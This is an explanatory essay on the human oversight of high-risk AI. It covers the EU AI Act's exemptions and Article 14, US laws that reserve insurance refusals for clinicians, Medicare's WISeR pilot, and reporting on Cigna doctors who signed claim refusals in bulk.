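The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes certain uses of AI as *high-risk*, whether or not the machine decides alone. These uses fall in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing and migration. The Act allows them but requires accuracy, documentation and human oversight, among other things.

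According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to do, and adding a human reviewer doesn't change that. An AI that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it rejects them itself or advises a recruiter.

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on the list if it does at least one of four things: performs a "narrow procedural task", improves the result of work a person has finished, detects departures from past decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment someone else will make. The Commission's non-binding guidelines, published in May 2026, give examples of each.

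| What the system does | Can the provider exempt it? |
|---|---|
| Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Yes, because it doesn't judge the applicants |
| Files visa documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Yes |
| Labels visa documents "useful" or "less useful" | No, because this is a judgement about the evidence |
| Flags contradictions in a decision an official has finished | Yes, if it leaves the outcome alone |
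| Shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Yes, because the information is general |
| Recommends how to decide that benefits case | No |

The AI Act exempts systems that perform a "narrow procedural task", which means one that doesn't involve the substance of a decision, however many kinds of case the system handles. A system with a narrow operating domain may not qualify. For example, a town might use an AI only to score applications for one heating grant, with a closed list of documents. That domain is very narrow, but scoring an application is a judgement, so it isn't a narrow procedural task.

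A copilot that recommends an answer to an official therefore can't use the exemption, while an autopilot that files documents without anyone checking can. This distinction makes sense if a recommendation shapes the official's decision, as the experiments on automation bias suggest it often does, but it makes less sense where a clerical step has serious consequences. Under the guidelines, a system that flags incomplete forms for an office to return could qualify. If it wrongly flags a complete application for housing benefit, the applicant may wait weeks for money they need for rent.

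Under the guidelines, a provider must also read the conditions narrowly, and an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. But a system that meets a condition needs no separate assessment of how much harm it could do. The law uses the type of task as a proxy for impact, which is easier than measuring impact directly but sometimes gives the wrong result.

### People, profiles and combined systems

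A listed system can't use the exemption if it profiles people. *Profiling* means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or likely behaviour. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement or prediction.

In one of the guidelines' examples, a tool compares recruiters' decisions with past patterns to find inconsistencies. Such a tool could fall under the third condition, but this one also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it stays high-risk. A customs system that assesses a shipping container's risk from its route and contents doesn't profile anyone.

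The rule is blunt, because it puts a tool that crudely estimates a job applicant's reliability in the same category as a system that determines a family's benefits. But it also means a provider can't avoid the rule by describing a credit score as "preparatory", which is roughly what SCHUFA tried to do under the GDPR.

A provider also cannot avoid regulation by dividing a system into harmless pieces. Suppose one program extracts facts from a benefits application, another compares them with the rules, and an AI agent combines the results into a recommendation. The European Commission would assess all three as one system if together they materially influence the decision.

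The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It has to record its reasons before selling the system and enter the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shortened the database entry. Providers no longer have to summarize why they consider the system exempt, so a journalist or a rejected applicant can learn that a provider used the exemption but not how it justified this.

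### Why medical devices follow another route

Medical AI mostly becomes high-risk under a different part of Article 6. That part applies to products covered by certain EU safety laws, and to their safety components, if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the vast majority of AI medical devices need one. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks doesn't apply to these devices, so the maker of an AI that reads one kind of image for one disease can't argue that the task is too narrow to regulate.

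This route requires more evidence about the machine than the exemption in Article 6(3), which depends on the provider's description of the task. A manufacturer has to satisfy an outside assessor about safety and performance. The difference is reasonable, because an error rate can be measured against later diagnoses, and there is no similar check for the fairness of a job interview.

The AI Act's current coverage of medical devices may not last. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to a different part of the Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke says would limit how far the Act applies to them. The 2026 amendments made this change for machinery but not for medical devices.

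The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For most systems already on the market by the relevant date, the rules apply only if the provider later changes the design significantly. A company can keep selling new units of an unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. AI products tend to change often, so most will probably come under the rules eventually, but the exception gives providers a reason to delay redesigns that would make old systems safer. Meanwhile, Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

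### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
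- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely.

This list describes abilities but doesn't require the overseer to use them on every case. An employer could let a high-risk system reject job applicants while a manager monitors the results, reverses individual rejections and can switch the system off. Article 14 seems to allow this kind of autopilot with a person on the loop, though Article 22 of the GDPR may not.

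Article 14's requirement that people be able to override a decision "in any particular situation" probably does not mean that they must review every decision, even though nobody can override a decision without seeing the situation. If it did, Article 14 would not need a separate rule requiring people to confirm each result of *remote biometric identification*, in which, for example, a camera compares faces in a crowd with a database. Under that rule, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

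This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The police might therefore be able to arrest a suspected thief without a second person confirming the match, although a shop would need two people to confirm it before banning the suspect. The need for speed may justify the exception in an emergency, but a wrongly identified person would usually suffer more from an arrest than from a ban.

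The requirement about automation bias will be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act places the duty mainly on providers, and argues that this doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. Even if a provider explains the danger in its manual and runs a training course, an employer can still give each reviewer 200 cases an hour. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Whether "support" includes enough time to review each case is likely to matter more than whether reviewers know about automation bias.

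### Letting software approve but not refuse

Several American states let software approve a request to a health insurer, but only a clinician may refuse one. Insurers often require a doctor to get approval before an expensive treatment, a process called *prior authorisation*, and they also review bills afterwards. In both cases they may refuse to pay because they consider the treatment medically unnecessary.

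Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's AI or other software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers must also check their tools' performance periodically and let regulators inspect them.

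The natural reading of the law is that an insurer may still let software approve requests for care. The ban on software decisions covers only denials, delays and changes, and an older provision in the same part of California law likewise reserves refusals for clinicians. The wording leaves some doubt, because another sentence allows only a clinician to determine medical necessity, and an approval could count as such a determination.

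Suppose, for example, that an insurer's AI handles 1,000 requests. It recommends approving 800, of which 8 are wrong and cost $1,500 each. It recommends refusing the other 200, of which 20 are wrong. A clinician's review costs $30.

Reviewing the approvals would cost $24,000 and save at most $12,000. Reviewing the refusals would cost $6,000, and a clinician who caught 60% of the wrong refusals would restore treatment to 12 patients. Ignoring the clinician's own mistakes, this review is worthwhile if a wrong refusal does more than $500 of harm on average, and a delayed cancer scan can do far more.

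An insurer that counted only its own losses might make the opposite choice, reviewing approvals and automating refusals. A wrong approval costs it $1,500, while a wrong refusal saves it money unless the patient appeals or sues. The lender that earns a late fee from its chatbot's mistake has the same conflict of interest, but in health insurance the customer can lose much more than a fee. This conflict is a better reason for the law than a general belief that people judge better than machines.

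Under this rule, insurers can still harm patients without refusing anything. Software that can't refuse requests has to pass every doubtful one to a clinician, and patients wait if the insurer employs too few clinicians. For a patient in pain, a six-week wait isn't very different from a refusal. California's law covers delay as well as denial, though it may be hard to prove that the software caused the delay when the visible cause is a staff shortage.

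### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026, Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and some disabled people, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

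A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Software can help with the review, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's rules. The doctor can resubmit a rejected request as often as necessary. The pilot doesn't cover emergency care.

The companies earn a share of Medicare's savings, adjusted for how well they perform. This gives them an incentive to refuse, and they employ the clinicians who are meant to check the refusals. Doctronic's reviewers in Utah were in a similar position, except that their employer benefited from approvals. A clinician's signature would protect patients better if the clinician's employer gained nothing from the decision.

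The number of refusals can't show whether WISeR works, because spending could fall through refusing useless treatments, useful ones or both. It would be more informative to know how many of the AI's recommended refusals clinicians rejected, how many of the refusals they issued were later reversed, and how patients fared after a refusal that stood. Reversals would still need careful interpretation, because busy doctors may not resubmit a sound request, and a request that succeeds the second time may simply have had a missing document.

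### When an approval is the dangerous mistake

A wrong approval can harm the patient as well as waste money. In a trial published in 2002, patients who had keyhole surgery for an arthritic knee did no better than patients who had a sham operation. Someone whose insurer wrongly approves such an operation risks an infection or a blood clot for no benefit. Several of WISeR's other services involve surgery or injections near the spine.

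Approvals can also involve large sums. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes outside hospitals rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Software that approves anything with the right codes is easy to exploit, because a dishonest clinic only has to learn which codes work. An insurer that automates approvals therefore has to check a sample of them and look for clinics whose requests suddenly increase.

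An insurer's approval is fairly safe, usually because a doctor has already recommended the treatment and the patient has agreed to it. The doctor may be mistaken, and may profit from the operation, but the insurer's software isn't the only check on whether it goes ahead.

The insurance rule, which reserves only unfavourable decisions for people, can't be a general principle. In Utah's prescription pilot, for which the state waived its licensing rules, the AI's approval is meant to authorise the medicine without any other clinician considering whether the patient should still take it. A mistaken approval there can kill, as can a mistaken all-clear on a mammogram, and a law that copied the insurance rule would let an AI make both mistakes without human review.

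### A signature every 1.2 seconds

A rule that only a clinician may refuse a claim is useful only if the clinician reviews the claim. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the code for the test or procedure with the code for the diagnosis. If the pair didn't match Cigna's list, the system flagged the claim for refusal, and doctors signed these refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that the doctors didn't open the patients' files.

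Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that didn't use AI and that let the company pay correctly coded claims faster. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't keep anyone from getting care.

The last point about impact is fair. Patients can't lose a blood test they have already had, but they can get a bill, and someone who has just paid several hundred dollars for one test may decide against the next. Cigna's point about AI matters less. A fixed list of codes is easier to inspect than a language model, but that doesn't affect whether a doctor reviewed the claim.

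An average of 1.2 seconds per refusal is hard to reconcile with a real review. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time in total. The doctors may have studied some claims carefully, but this average allows two minutes on at most one claim in 100, with no time for the others. They must have caught almost none of the errors that only the patient's file could reveal.

This doesn't prove that many of the refusals were wrong. If an insurance plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, matching the codes may give the right answer nearly every time, and a doctor would add little. Neither Cigna nor ProPublica published an error rate, and one can't be worked out from appeals because few patients appeal. In an internal document that the reporters obtained, Cigna expected only about 5% to do so.

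If the matching really was that reliable, Cigna could have argued openly that no doctor was needed. It couldn't reasonably rely on the speed of an autopilot and also have the legal protection of a doctor's decision. PxDx was an autopilot by the definition used here for most of its refusals, because nobody reviewed the case, even though a person acted before each decision took effect.

Li and colleagues argue that whoever signs off needs the evidence, the time and the power to act. Cigna's doctors presumably had the power to reject a proposed refusal, and could have opened the file. They lacked the time, or a reason to take it. Longer reviews wouldn't have been very expensive. At $150 an hour, a one-minute review costs $2.50, compared with five cents for 1.2 seconds. For all 300,000 claims, that comes to $750,000, or about 15 doctors working full-time over the two months.

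A signature without a review does not catch errors, but it can still have a purpose. It identifies who is answerable for the decision, and may lead that person to object to a system they distrust. It can also leave the doctor with the blame for decisions made elsewhere, as Hanhart and colleagues warned about eye care.

Legislators have started to describe the review they want instead of just requiring a signature. California, for example, lists what a clinician must consider. A 2025 Arizona law goes further, requiring an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Utah's draft law excludes reviewers who have too little time or information.

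The usefulness of these definitions depends on the evidence regulators collect. A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but doctors could satisfy it by leaving a file open on the screen. The share of proposed refusals that doctors reject is as ambiguous as any other approval rate. A regulator could learn more by having insurers plant a few plainly wrong refusals in each doctor's queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and block them before they reach patients. This would help identify doctors who sign refusals without checking them.
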